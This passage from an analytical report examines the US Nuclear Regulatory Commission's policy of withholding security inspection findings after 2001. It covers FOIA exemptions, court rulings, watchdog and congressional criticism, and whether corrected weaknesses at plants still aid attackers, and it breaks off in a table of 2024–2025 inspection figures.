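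Cyr and Reyes found that courts had accepted the argument in several fields. In the case closest to the NRC's position, a federal court in California allowed the customs service in 2003 to withhold data on cargo inspections at seaports. Combined with other known facts, the data could have helped people get around the law. Smugglers could have used it to compare ports, much as attackers could use inspection findings to compare nuclear plants.

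The task force's guidance also barred agencies from using the mosaic argument to withhold facts that are already widely available, and the task force understood that agencies across the government used the argument sparingly. But the guidance did not require officials to have conclusive proof that a release would do harm, and it let them protect information that had once been public but had become hard to find.

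This looseness is the argument's main weakness. An official can nearly always imagine some other fact that would make a given fact dangerous, and a critic cannot prove that no such fact exists. The argument is also much stronger for a named plant than for the industry as a whole because, as UCS pointed out, a nationwide trend does not show which plant has a problem.

The NRC did not apply the mosaic argument strictly to its own records, either. Besides the old findings on its website, it left paper records in former public document rooms at libraries near nuclear plants, including some it would by then have withheld. Reyes reported that an NRC employee once removed the collection from a library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant, and that the agency promptly returned it. He argued that the records could stay in the libraries because they were old, plants had improved their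 security since, and retrieving them would cost more than it was worth.

### The legal grounds

The NRC could stop updating most of its website without any special legal power. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish certain records without being asked, such as final orders, statements of policy, and staff manuals that affect the public. The NRC had long published far more than this, and it could decide for itself whether to continue. Cyr and Reyes advised it to be careful when making that decision, because once a fact appears in one public document, the agency will find it extremely difficult to withhold it elsewhere.

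The security inspection manuals were a harder case. The NRC had taken some of the security chapters off its website in 2004, but the task force listed the agency's inspection manuals among the records that the law requires the agency to publish, apart from any exempt passages.

When someone files a FOIA request, the agency must review the record line by line and release every part that no exemption covers. Congress had not widened the exemptions after September 2001, so the NRC could withhold security findings only under the existing ones.

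| FOIA exemption | What it protects | How it applied to security inspections, according to the task force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Internal rules and practices | Covered internal analyses and inspection reports if release could help a terrorist |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | Covered Safeguards Information, including uncorrected weaknesses |
| 4 | Confidential business information from outside the government | Covered security details supplied by plants |
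| 5 | Internal advice and drafts | Did not cover final decisions |
| 7 | Law enforcement records | Covered focused investigations, but not routine inspection reports |

Exemption 3 is the strongest of these, but it does not cover most of the disputed material. A weakness the plant has not yet corrected can count as Safeguards Information, but a finding's colour rating alone, or a short note on a corrected fault, generally cannot.

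For the rest, the NRC relied heavily on its own rule, 10 CFR 2.390. The rule treats correspondence and reports "to or from the NRC" about a plant's physical protection as if they were commercial or financial information, which brings them under Exemption 4. Before September 2001, according to Reyes, the NRC applied the rule to security information that plants submitted. It then extended the rule to material it had already published, including some inspection reports. He expected the volume of withheld material to keep growing.

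The extension is open to challenge, because the task force's own guidance says that information must come from outside the government to qualify for Exemption 4. A plant's alarm plan meets that condition, but a colour that the NRC itself has given to an inspector's observation does not obviously do so. The task force could rely on Exemption 2 instead for such material.

### Milner v. Department of the Navy

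Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 a federal appeals court read this broadly in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms*, a case about a training manual for law enforcement agents. The court allowed an agency to withhold mainly internal material if disclosure would help people evade the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2". It suited the NRC because an agency that met the test did not have to weigh the public's interest in disclosure. Diaz's news release had mentioned information that "could assist in the circumvention of law", which closely follows the language of High 2.

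Cyr and Reyes recommended that the NRC keep using it but warned that its scope was uncertain. No appeals court had approved it since September 2001 for the kind of security information the NRC withheld. In 2003 a federal court in Utah had rejected it for maps of the flooding that would follow a breach of two large dams, but let the government withhold the maps under Exemption 7(F), which protects people's lives and physical safety.

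The Supreme Court abolished High 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* in March 2011. Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, had asked for data and maps showing how far the damage from an explosion at a naval munitions base might spread. The Navy refused, arguing that disclosure would threaten the security of the base and the people around it. The Court ruled 8–1 that "personnel" in Exemption 2 refers to matters such as hiring, discipline and pay, so the exemption did not cover the data or maps. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but noted that the government could instead classify the information, rely on Exemption 7 or ask Congress for a new law.

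Although the ruling did not require the NRC to put anything back on its website, it removed the ground for withholding that best fitted the agency's own inspection reports. Exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records, looks like the natural replacement. Justice Samuel Alito argued in a separate opinion that such records can include those compiled to prevent crime or protect a site. To rely on this exemption, the NRC would have to explain why its task force said in 2005 that routine security inspection reports do not qualify. The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by dropping the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, but that change helps the NRC less with its inspectors' reports than with information that plants submit.

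Even a sound exemption would only allow the NRC to withhold a finding. Cyr and Reyes acknowledged that the law often permits either withholding or release, and that the decision then depends on technical and security judgements.

### Confidentiality and candour

Exemptions 4 and 5 both reflect the idea that people speak more frankly in private, though neither Diaz nor Tracy made that argument. Exemption 5 protects frank advice among officials. Under Exemption 4, courts have let agencies withhold a company's information if disclosure would make such information harder to obtain in future. A leading case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), concerned reports analysing significant events at plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had given them to the NRC voluntarily on condition that the agency keep them confidential.

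A plant's security manager might be more willing to disclose that an alarm has been unreliable for months if the disclosure will not appear in the local newspaper. This argument is strongest for problems that inspectors might not find themselves. It is weaker for the inspections, because plants have to let inspectors in. The NRC also depends on the same companies for frank answers about safety, and it publishes those findings. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, raised a different objection to a proposed expansion of Safeguards Information. POGO (2005) argued that secrecy "conveniently conceals safety failings" from the journalists and citizens who hold the government to account.

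### The industry's view

When the NRC asked for comments in 2008, the Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the agency was already very open. According to Borchardt, the institute cited the public meetings on plants' performance, the cover letters, the ROP website, and the NRC's contacts with Congress and state governments. It thought this struck a reasonable balance between the public's right to know and the need to protect sensitive information.

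The institute was defending a less secretive system than the one the NRC had adopted in 2004, because the cover letters began only in 2006. Some of the institute's examples also had little to do with security, which the NRC still excluded from its yearly public meetings about individual plants.

Borchardt partly supported withholding. He called the existing arrangement "viable, conservative, and reasonable" because it let the public know that an inspection had taken place while keeping back details that could help an attacker. But he also recommended releasing more information in the cover letters. His staff would release a result only if it disclosed no vulnerability, could not help anyone plan an attack, and concerned a weakness that the plant had corrected or compensated for. They considered the 2004 test and still concluded that the fuller letters would meet these conditions.

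## The case for disclosure made by watchdogs and members of Congress

NRC staff concluded in 2008 that the agency could release more information about security inspections without helping an attacker. Advocacy groups had been telling the agency this since August 2004. UCS wanted the old ratings back on the website, POGO wanted a public account of each failed force-on-force exercise, and Public Citizen wanted to know who could overrule the NRC. A few members of Congress also took up the subject, mostly between August 2004 and March 2005.

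### The ratings UCS wanted back

UCS began its 2008 comments by accepting that the NRC had needed to withhold more security information from the public after September 2001. But it thought people should have the same right as before the attacks to question the NRC about everything that remained public.

UCS's main demand was that the NRC return all the security indicators and findings to the public part of the ROP. The agency had asked what else its cover letters should contain, when it should talk to the public, and whether people preferred meetings, redacted reports or web pages. UCS gave almost the same answer every time, and it considered the cover letters the wrong tool. For safety, the NRC tells the public how a plant is doing mainly through a quarterly colour-coded summary, and only people who want the details of a finding need to open an inspection report. UCS wanted security to work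 the same way, except that, as a precaution, a finding would not appear until the first quarterly update after the plant had corrected the weakness or adequately compensated for it.

UCS also asked the NRC to publish the procedure that inspectors use to choose a finding's colour. Without it, a reader who sees "greater-than-Green" can't tell how serious a lapse must be to get that rating. UCS thought publication would help the NRC too, because people would more readily accept that most Green findings were not serious if they could see how other layers of protection back up the one that failed. The procedure is the same for every plant and doesn't describe any particular one, so it wouldn't show an attacker where to find a lapse, though it might reveal which lapses inspectors treat as minor.

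This proposal would keep some discussions private. Plants can bring real events to the NRC's monthly ROP meetings and suggest how an indicator should count them. UCS accepted that the NRC could discuss security events of this kind in private, as long as it debated general questions about the security indicators in the open part of the meeting. UCS pointed out that Congress had held many public hearings on nuclear security since 2001 and had closed only the sensitive portions.

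### POGO's list for failed exercises

POGO concentrated on force-on-force exercises, and there it asked for much more than UCS did. In *POGO's Public Comments on "Security Inspection and Security Performance Assessment of NRC Licensees"* (2008), it argued that when guards fail to protect the target sets, the NRC could release "a good deal of information" without revealing current vulnerabilities. It listed eight things:

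1. the results
2. what other failures occurred
3. why the failures happened
4. when they happened
5. whether the mock attackers reached the target sets
6. what damage could have occurred
7. any general problems that other plants might share
8. how the plant corrected the problems

The NRC did not publish this much about Vermont Yankee even in 2002. The website's entry on that finding satisfied UCS, but it would have fallen short of POGO's standard because it did not explain why the guards had failed.

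The seventh item is the hardest to reconcile with POGO's promise to protect current vulnerabilities. If a failed exercise exposes a problem that ten plants share, the plant that failed will have compensatory measures in place before the inspectors leave, but the other nine may not. POGO did not explain how the NRC should handle such a case, though the NRC could presumably wait to disclose the problem until all ten plants had addressed it.

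### Why POGO distrusted the good results

POGO called the NRC's cover letters and its yearly report to Congress "meaningless to the public". Its example was a resident of Westchester County, New York, who worries about the Indian Point plant. She could learn nothing about Indian Point from the yearly report, which names no plants. The cover letters did name the plant, but in POGO's view they did not adequately explain the inspectors' criteria or how they carried out the inspection.

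POGO also doubted the totals. It understood the 2007 report to list only five findings from security inspections. (UCS, citing the report for 2007, counted ten findings from 66 force-on-force inspections over three years, so the two groups were probably counting different periods or different inspections.) A POGO staff member had attended more than 50 exercises at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites and seen failures, some significant, at most of them. POGO found it hard to believe that commercial plants were doing so much better.

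The comparison is loose because the two agencies test against different threats. POGO's own main suspicion was that the NRC's test was too easy, and an easier test produces fewer failures. It complained that the mock attackers were too few and too lightly armed. It also claimed that plants learned of an exercise six to eight months ahead, chose which guards would take part, and knew to within two or three hours when the attack would come. If so, a low number of findings might reflect the test as much as the guards, and readers of the public report could not tell. According to POGO, they could not even learn how many mock attacks the NRC had run.

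In September 2004, Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute defended giving plants advance notice of mock attacks. He was testifying before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Reform, in a hearing published as *Homeland Security* (2005). He said a site has to know the date because guards with real weapons must still protect the plant while others play out the attack. The guards do not know the scenario. But Fertel also called it "silly" that he could not tell the subcommittee how many exercises each plant would run every year, because the number was protected information.

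### Publicity as pressure on the plants

Both groups thought that public results would make plants safer, but for different reasons. UCS described the ROP as a report card that investors read. It said that Wall Street had been known to lower its projections for a company when a plant's ratings got worse, which gave managers a reason to avoid findings above Green and to recover quickly from any they received. After August 2004, managers of a plant with good safety ratings and poor security no longer faced that pressure. UCS concluded that the NRC had made its own security rules harder to enforce. UCS did not name a company or give any figures, and its evidence came from safety ratings, so the size of the effect on security is a guess.

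POGO argued that public embarrassment over one plant's security would push the others to improve. Its best example came from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy and is outside the NRC's authority. In a recent exercise there, mock attackers had overwhelmed the guards and reached highly enriched uranium and plutonium. According to POGO, the department itself called the result "catastrophic". The laboratory took compensatory measures. After a major news magazine reported the failure, the department ordered better training and weapons testing at all its sites. POGO saw a similar effect after film of sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom plant became public.

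At Livermore, the immediate repair came before the publicity and the wider reforms came after it, as one would expect if publicity mainly helps other sites. But POGO inferred from the order of events that the publicity caused the reforms, and a failure that bad might have led to them anyway.

Brian (2004), in *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian*, told an NRC conference that POGO had also raised security concerns privately for nearly two years and received replies that said "essentially nothing". The NRC did not investigate one of these concerns, a weakness involving fences and storm drains, because POGO could not say which plants had it. Guards who complained to the agency fared little better. One reported several badly placed guard posts, including one whose gun port was a foot off the ground, so that he could see only ankles. The NRC asked the company about his complaint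 and accepted its answer without contacting him.

Brian said the NRC's general counsel threatened to prosecute POGO for revealing Safeguards Information after it went public with a letter criticising an exercise at Indian Point. POGO was a party to this dispute, but if her account is accurate, outsiders who tried to fill the gaps in the official record lacked information and also faced legal risk.

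However, even by Brian's account, publicity was not the only route to reform. She credited the most significant security upgrades of 2003 to Commissioner McGaffigan, who had driven out to meet several dozen guards, listened to their complaints about overtime and training, and ordered changes. UCS seems to have meant the same reforms when it said that a public September 2002 report, *Nuclear Power Plant Security: Voices from Inside the Fences*, prompted the NRC's April 2003 orders on training and fitness for duty. Both explanations could be true, since the report may well have been the reason for McGaffigan's trip.

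As another example of useful outside pressure, UCS cited an April 2003 petition in which it and a local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC for a new rule. UCS believed the petition had strongly influenced the part of the NRC's 2007 security rule on how safety and security measures affect each other. Both the report and the petition came before August 2004, while the security ratings were still online, so neither shows what critics could achieve without the ratings. UCS added that nobody could know how many other improvements the NRC had missed by keeping the public at a distance.

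### Who could overrule the NRC

Michele Boyd, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, objected as soon as the NRC announced the policy on 4 August 2004. According to CBS News' *Feds Mum On Nuclear Lapses*, she told the commissioners that the public had "zero confidence" in the agency and that hiding the results would not create any. Two weeks later, Public Citizen asked the NRC what authority it had to decide alone which information was dangerous, whether anyone could appeal, and what oversight existed.

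Tracy replied that the Freedom of Information Act leaves such decisions to each agency. Within the NRC, supervisors and managers in two offices applied the new policy to particular documents. He pointed to appeals and lawsuits over refused requests, and to Congress, whose oversight committees the Commission kept informed. Public Citizen had also asked whether the NRC had followed the oversight procedures in this case, but Tracy did not answer that directly.

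His answer left a gap, because a court can decide whether an exemption covers a particular record but not whether the NRC would be wiser to publish security ratings every quarter. Only Congress could really press the NRC on that, and only if enough members were interested. In its 2008 comments, UCS proposed a temporary panel of outsiders with security clearances to check what the agency was withholding. On a related issue, Public Citizen (2005) called on the NRC in March 2005 to withdraw a proposed rule that would have widened the category of Safeguards Information, a change the group thought might be illegal.

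UCS thought the NRC's inconsistency showed why somebody should be checking. It pointed to the plants' answers to the NRC's questions about guards' attentiveness. Exelon had published all of its answers and the Tennessee Valley Authority had published none, so UCS argued that either Exelon had revealed sensitive information or the Authority had hidden something harmless. UCS had made the same argument about records that the NRC restricted in one place and left open in another.

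Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, disagreed with UCS in that earlier dispute and thought the NRC had acted appropriately. It argued that perfect consistency might be a virtue for an agency with unlimited resources and no other work. This is a fair defence of the NRC's decision to leave old paper files in public reading rooms, but it works less well for the answers about guards' attentiveness, because the NRC had written the questions and could have told plants in advance what to publish. UCS suggested that the NRC do this in future and require every plant to release at least its cover letter.

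### The missing explanation for the reversal

The critics kept asking what had changed since the NRC reviewed the security ratings and put them back online. The agency gave its most specific answer in October 2004, after receiving many letters of protest. In *NRC Response to Letters to NRC Chairman Nils J. Diaz* (2004), it argued that terrorists could use even colour-coded findings to pick out plants that needed improvement.

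That explains why the NRC would want to hide a plant's colour as well as the description behind it, but not why it had accepted the same risk two years earlier, when the website listed the same plants in the same colours.

UCS conjectured that the commissioners feared bad press from the new force-on-force exercises, and the timing makes this slightly more plausible. Diaz (2004) told Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts that during the pilot exercises of 2003 and 2004, the NRC had not enforced its rules in the usual way for findings that arose from the exercise method or from the tougher new design basis threat. Poor performance in an exercise was to begin counting in full in November 2004, three months after the NRC stopped publishing security ratings.

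A more ordinary explanation is that the decision may have grown out of the Commission's wider review of sensitive documents, which was already under way in 2003. It looks bad that the commissioners kept their March 2004 vote quiet until August, but an NRC spokesman told reporters that the staff had needed the time to carry out the decision. The date is consistent with concern about either attackers or headlines. UCS added that the motive, if it was one, no longer applied by 2008, because the NRC had by then completed a full cycle of the new exercises.

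### Criticism in Congress

Markey, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, was the first member of Congress on record against the policy. He said in August 2004 that it would deepen public scepticism about the NRC and raised doubts about whether the agency was doing enough to protect reactors. On 23 August he sent Diaz seven questions, five of them about the force-on-force exercises. He used the sixth to ask why the NRC could not publish even information that did not concern weaknesses at particular reactors, and the seventh to request every record of the decision, including contacts with the industry.

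Diaz's answer to the sixth question largely repeated his public wording about balance and misuse. He added that the staff planned a public report with general information about plants' performance. That met part of Markey's objection, but Diaz did not explain why the NRC also had to withhold general material such as inspection procedures. He promised to send the records separately.

The House hearing of 14 September 2004 was mainly about guards, exercises and air attacks, but several members raised the withholding of inspection findings. Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked, "What has changed to make this information unacceptable for public review?" He entered into the record Public Citizen's letter and a request for information from a coalition of public interest groups. He also wondered whether the NRC would tell the public about another case like Davis-Besse,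 an Ohio reactor where corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Davis-Besse was a poor comparison because it was a safety failure, and the NRC was still publishing its safety findings.

Bernard Sanders of Vermont accepted that the NRC should not describe its defences to al-Qaeda. But people near the Vermont Yankee plant had once been able to see the security results and object if they thought them inadequate, and he asked how they could now know that the plant was well protected. Reyes replied that intelligence officials had warned the NRC against releasing details that could help an attacker, and that the agency would publish a summary instead. He did not respond to Sanders's complaint that the NRC had made the change without much public discussion. When Sanders asked about information requests that people had filed before the policy took effect, Reyes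 said the NRC would apply the new guidelines to them too.

At the hearing, Lochbaum also argued that the NRC's secrecy was misdirected. Since 2001 it had required stricter background checks only for workers who could move around a plant without an escort. He testified that thousands of others could still get blueprints, risk studies and schedules of equipment outages, and compared this to a drive-through service for attackers. His argument was a good one about plant documents, but it applies less to inspection ratings, and the NRC could have answered it by tightening the checks. He also warned that critics who could not speak to the NRC in meetings would speak to the press instead. Christopher Shays, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, agreed that the agency was using security as an excuse to avoid a discussion that had become more necessary.

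Jim Wells of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the subcommittee that the public deserved "a lot more openness". He said he understood the need for security, but that his auditors sometimes felt they did not get enough cooperation from regulators like the NRC. The NRC had given those auditors access to the secret design basis threat, so his complaint cannot have been only about keeping information from terrorists.

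At least one subcommittee member, C. A. Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland, did not lean towards disclosure. He wanted a closer look at how the NRC classified information, but said that public disclosure must not compromise security. A month after the hearing, Diaz wrote to Shays to address members' concerns. In the letter (NRC, 2004), he defended the agency's inspections, its treatment of minor violations and the independence of the mock attackers, but did not mention the withholding.

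In March 2005 Markey made a broader complaint. According to Government Executive's *Lawmaker slams NRC over access to information* (2005), he accused the NRC of a "disturbing pattern" of keeping information from Congress, the press and the public, and asked its inspector general to investigate. He objected in particular that the agency had let its proceedings continue while some participants could not get the documents they needed. Like UCS, he accepted that some secrecy was necessary. The NRC noted in a December 2004 letter to him that he had recognised the need to suspend its online document library that October.

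After that, members of Congress seem to have rarely criticized the withholding of ratings directly. Few known hearings or letters from 2005 to 2009 address the withholding itself rather than plant security in general. Congress passed the reporting requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, but this mostly helped its own members, since the public version leaves out the details.

### Company-led exercises from 2028

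A change in 2026 affects one of the NRC's old answers to its critics. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute chose Wackenhut, which guarded nearly half of the nuclear sites, to supply the mock attackers. Peter Stockton of POGO predicted that nobody would believe the results "when you have Wackenhut test Wackenhut". Diaz conceded a perceived conflict of interest, but he told Markey that the NRC alone would design the official exercises and evaluate the plants' performance. Members of the public, who could not see the results, were therefore trusting the regulator rather than the company.

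*Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reported that the NRC voted to let companies lead their own security drills from 2028. The agency may still observe the drills or check the results. But if it keeps withholding the details, the public will have to trust a plant's owner to run a demanding test of its own guards.

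## Whether a corrected weakness still helps an attacker

UCS and POGO did not ask the NRC to publish weaknesses that an attacker could still use. They argued that by the time a security finding reached the public, the plant would have dealt with the problem. Set out as steps, the argument is:

1. A plant immediately corrects every security finding or compensates for it.
2. An attacker cannot exploit a weakness that the plant has corrected or compensated for.
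3. The NRC can therefore describe the weakness in public without helping an attacker.

The first premise came from the NRC itself. The Project On Government Oversight said commissioners and staff had assured it that plants put compensatory measures in place before the inspectors left, and that the measures eliminated the weaknesses found in mock attacks. The staff used a version of the argument in 2008. Borchardt thought the NRC could publish each plant's score on the remaining security indicator, partly because the scores describe the past and a plant must act promptly when its score crosses a set limit. The dispute is mostly about the second premise.

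### The NRC's changing rule on corrected weaknesses

The NRC's regulations used to reflect the critics' view. Under the rule, which Reyes quoted in an appendix to his October 2004 paper, Safeguards Information included uncorrected weaknesses in a plant's security system, but information about weaknesses "may be released after corrections have been made". In August 2004 the NRC stopped publishing even the colour of a finding, although its rule for more tightly protected material still allowed it to describe a weakness once the plant had fixed it. This did not break the rule, which permitted release but did not require it.

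Six months later the NRC proposed a regulation, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005), that would have added "vulnerabilities or weaknesses corrected in a security system" to the protected category. Wilfully disclosing protected information without authority is a crime. OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal agencies, asked the NRC to restore the provision on releasing corrected weaknesses. The final regulation, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), listed "uncorrected" weaknesses instead. The NRC described both versions as the minimum restrictions necessary, so it must have decided in between that it didn't need to restrict corrected weaknesses.

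It did not fully restore the old wording, however. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, as it stood in July 2026, whether a corrected weakness can be disclosed depends on an assessment of factors such as "trending analyses" and the effect on other plants with similar security systems. This wording may change too, because the broad revision of security rules that the NRC proposed in June, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), also covers the handling of Safeguards Information.

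Most inspection findings fall outside that category, and the NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* still names Reyes's 2004 paper as the guidance for them. Under that guidance, staff may publish a sensitive safety finding once the plant has corrected the problem, but they withhold security findings even after the problem is fixed.

### Temporary measures

A compensatory measure can be good enough against an attacker who knows nothing about it and less effective against one who does. A guard posted beside a broken alarm may well stop an intruder who happens to come that way, but someone who has read about the alarm knows that the plant is now relying on one person's attention. The NRC could therefore have been reluctant to publish without thinking such measures nearly worthless, which is what UCS took its reluctance to mean.

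In December 2007 the NRC questioned its licensees about whether guards were staying attentive, so it had reason to doubt that a posted guard was always as good as a working alarm.

The objection supports a delay, though, rather than permanent secrecy. In 2006, the NRC staff planned to delay cover letters only for weaknesses that remained exploitable, which implies that some interim measures left a plant exposed but most did not. If the NRC always waited until an inspector had checked the permanent repair, the objection would no longer apply, but residents might wait a long time to learn about the worst findings.

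### Faults that other plants share

Plants buy equipment from the same suppliers, and one company may run several plants under the same procedures. In 2004, Wackenhut guarded nearly half of the nuclear sites. If inspectors that year had found a flaw in how it trained guards at one plant, that plant could have retrained its guards within days while the flaw remained at the others.

This is probably the best objection to the critics' second premise. Leaving out the plant's name, which removes much of the danger in other cases, does little good here because an attacker can learn what to look for from the description. Delaying publication until every affected plant has acted would help, and the NRC can warn plants through security advisories that the public does not see. But the agency would have to know which plants shared the fault, and inspectors who find a problem at one site may not realise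 how common it is.

### Patterns and repairs

Suppose inspectors find a problem with access control at the same plant in three successive inspections, and the plant fixes each one. A reader of the findings could still guess that the plant is bad at access control and that a fourth problem is likely. The phrase "trending analyses" in the current regulation presumably refers to such inferences. Their strength depends on whether problems recur in the same area, and neither the NRC nor its critics showed whether they do.

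The NRC did not treat patterns in its findings consistently. Its public cover letters disclosed when a finding involved human performance, and several such findings at one plant would reveal more about its management than a single broken gate would.

Describing a repair can also be more sensitive than describing the fault, because the repair is part of the plant's present defences. This complicates POGO's request that the NRC explain how each plant had corrected the problems exposed in a failed exercise. Cyr and Reyes listed "improvements or upgrades to the security system" as Safeguards Information. The NRC could sometimes avoid this problem by announcing that a plant had made a repair, without describing it.

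Disclosure might do harm even if an attacker learned nothing usable. The NRC argued in 2008 that releasing Safeguards Information could reduce the deterrent value of a plant's defences. Someone who read about a history of corrected failures might conclude that the guards were easier to beat than they looked. The same history might also deter attackers by showing that the NRC found weaknesses and made plants fix them. The NRC gave no evidence on which effect was larger.

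### The staff's three criteria

According to Borchardt, the staff's 2008 conditions for releasing information were that it disclosed no vulnerability, that it could not help an attacker, and that the plant had corrected the issue or adequately compensated for it. The first and third conditions covered general issues as well as problems at one site.

The third condition is roughly the critics' first premise. The staff added the other two because they did not think correction alone makes a finding safe to describe. They still thought the NRC could safely disclose the colour and general area of each finding.

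Two invented findings show how the criteria work. In the first, a clerk at one plant forgets to cancel the badges of some contractors who have left. The plant cancels the badges the day an inspector notices, confirms that nobody has used them, and changes its procedure. In the second, an inspector discovers that a type of sensor does not always work as its maker claims. The inspected plant posts guards until it can replace its sensors, but many other plants use the same type and some have not yet acted. The criteria would probably lead to these decisions:

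| What the NRC might publish | Badges at one plant | Sensors, while some plants have not acted | Sensors, after every plant has replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, colour and general area | Publish | Wait | Publish |
| One sentence on what went wrong | Probably publish | Withhold | Probably publish |
| Technical cause and details of the repair | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The badge finding is easy to judge unless one reads the second condition literally. Knowing that a plant once lost track of its contractors might give an attacker an idea, and hardly any fact about security is certain to be useless. The staff cannot have meant the condition so strictly, because they thought a named plant's Yellow finding in access control could meet it. In practice they must have been asking whether a fact would help an attacker enough to matter, which is close to the NRC's 2002 test.

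In the sensor case, the third condition delays the release of even the finding's colour until the slowest plant has acted. People living near the inspected plant would wait because of a problem somewhere else. The technical details might have to stay private even after every nuclear plant had replaced its sensors, since other kinds of buildings could still be using the same type. The staff also wanted to avoid helping anyone attack critical infrastructure outside the NRC's authority.

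The staff's conclusion is good evidence for the critics because the staff could read the withheld findings and knew which had only interim fixes. They gave other federal security agencies a chance to comment, and informed the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, among others. Borchardt reported no objections from these agencies. But he did not show how the criteria applied to any real finding. His recommendation was mainly about colours and general areas, so it offers less support for POGO's request that the NRC explain why guards had failed.

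### Findings that the public could read

Tracy defended leaving the old security ratings online, arguing that the public had already seen them and that they were less useful to an attacker because they were old and the weaknesses had been corrected. But some were not very old, since the last quarter on the website had ended only about four months before the NRC announced the new policy.

Neither of Tracy's two reasons can have been enough on its own. If age and correction were enough, the NRC could have published the findings from the spring of 2004 that autumn, but it did not. The NRC had also removed some inspection manual chapters that the public had already seen, so earlier publication cannot have been enough either. The agency seems to have thought that age and correction made a finding less dangerous, but not safe enough to publish for the first time.

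Other rules set a date after which information stops being sensitive. The NRC's own regulation lifts the Safeguards Information controls on a schedule of nuclear shipments ten days after the last shipment in the series. Reyes quoted a federal rule for airports from May 2004, the same month the Commission lowered its threshold for withholding. Under that rule, the Transportation Security Administration would release the airport's name, a description of the violation and the regulation concerned twelve months after a security violation, but would never release the gate or other exact location. A violation at an airport may be less revealing than a failed defence of a reactor, but the rule shows that an agency with the same fear of terrorism thought it enough to wait a year and withhold the exact location.

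Plant operators differed in how much they published of their answers to Bulletin 2007-01, the NRC's questions about guards' attentiveness. Exelon published everything, while the Tennessee Valley Authority published nothing. UCS joked that the Authority might have written the secret number of attackers in the design basis threat on every page so that every page would count as sensitive.

The answers dealt with how plants were managing their guards at the time, so they could have been more useful to an attacker than an old finding. If publishing them was dangerous, Exelon had exposed several plants at once. Yet its full answer was still in the NRC's online library when UCS cited it in September 2008, months after Exelon sent it. This suggests that neither the company nor the NRC was very worried. It does not prove that the Authority was wrong to withhold its own answer, which may have contained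 different details. It is also easier for a plant to publish its answer when it has nothing awkward to report.

The failed exercise at Lawrence Livermore is a more extreme case. The mock attackers reached the nuclear material in two scenarios, one in which they would steal it and one in which they would build a crude nuclear device on the spot. POGO said it learned some of the specifics itself and that the Energy Department admitted others. POGO wrote that the public discussion was "not considered a roadmap to terrorists".

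POGO did not identify who had made that judgement, and it was arguing for disclosure. Its account also leaves unclear how much operational detail became public. Still, people openly discussed a failure of this severity at Livermore, and the department confirmed parts of it, while the site had only interim protection. At that time, the NRC was withholding the exact colours of much less serious findings.

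### Whether published findings have ever aided an attack

Tracy, Reyes and Borchardt, the NRC officials who defended or reviewed the policy in these papers, cited no attack that a published inspection finding had made easier. They may have known of one from classified sources. But even if a thorough search found no such attack, that would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because serious attacks on nuclear plants are so rare.

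Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious attack on any US plant was 1% a year without published findings and that publication doubled it to 2%. The NRC had security ratings online for roughly four years between 2000 and 2004. The chance of no attack in four years would be about 96% without publication and 92% with it, so four years without an attack would be almost as likely if publication doubled the risk as if it had no effect. They would count against a much larger effect, because if publication had raised the yearly chance to 50%, the chance of no attack would have been only about 6%.

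Attackers also leave little trace of what they read. An attacker might use the ratings to rule out a well-defended plant, or give up at the planning stage, and nobody would connect either decision with the NRC's website. Since the NRC stopped publishing new findings in 2004, the lack of attacks in the years after that is very weak evidence of what publication would have done.

A confirmed case would be more informative, but investigators would still have to establish that the attacker had used the finding and could not easily have learned the same thing elsewhere. They would also have to know whether the plant had corrected the weakness by the time of the attack. If it had not, the case would support waiting for repairs and would not refute the critics' second premise.

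### Evidence that would settle the question

The NRC could test part of the question in its own exercises. It could give some teams of mock attackers a plant's corrected findings as the public would see them, give other teams nothing, and compare how they did. NRC inspectors normally help write the scenarios, and they know far more than any published summary contains, so apart from the findings, the teams in this test would have to use only what an outsider could find out.

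Full exercises would take years to show whether the findings help attackers. UCS counted 66 force-on-force inspections in three years, or about 44 exercises a year at two per inspection. If the findings raised the attackers' success rate from 10% to 20%, the NRC would need roughly 200 exercises with the findings and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take about nine years. Tabletop drills would be quicker because several teams could plan attacks on the same plant and inspectors could judge the plans without anyone staging them.

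The NRC could check the objection about patterns without new tests. Its records show every finding at every plant, so its staff could calculate how often a plant with a corrected problem in one area of security has another problem in that area within, say, three years. If these plants had problems in that area no more often than other plants, an attacker would learn little about present weaknesses from past findings. The NRC could publish the overall result without identifying any plant.

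The NRC would need to know how long interim measures stay in place and how well they work against mock attackers who know about them. For shared faults, it could review old findings to see how many also applied at other plants and how long the last plant took to fix them. If nearly all plants had acted within six months, for example, the NRC could choose a publication delay with some confidence and make exceptions for the slow cases.

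## What a reader can learn from ratings and totals

An outsider judging nuclear security must rely mainly on the two-way labels and the yearly totals. There is no particular reason to doubt their accuracy, but very different situations can produce the same label or total, and the published material rarely shows which situation applies.

### The results for 2025

In 2025 the NRC carried out 162 security inspections, 156 of them at power plants and six at two facilities that process highly enriched uranium. It recorded 64 findings. The table compares these results with the NRC's 2024 figures.

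| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 180 | 162 |
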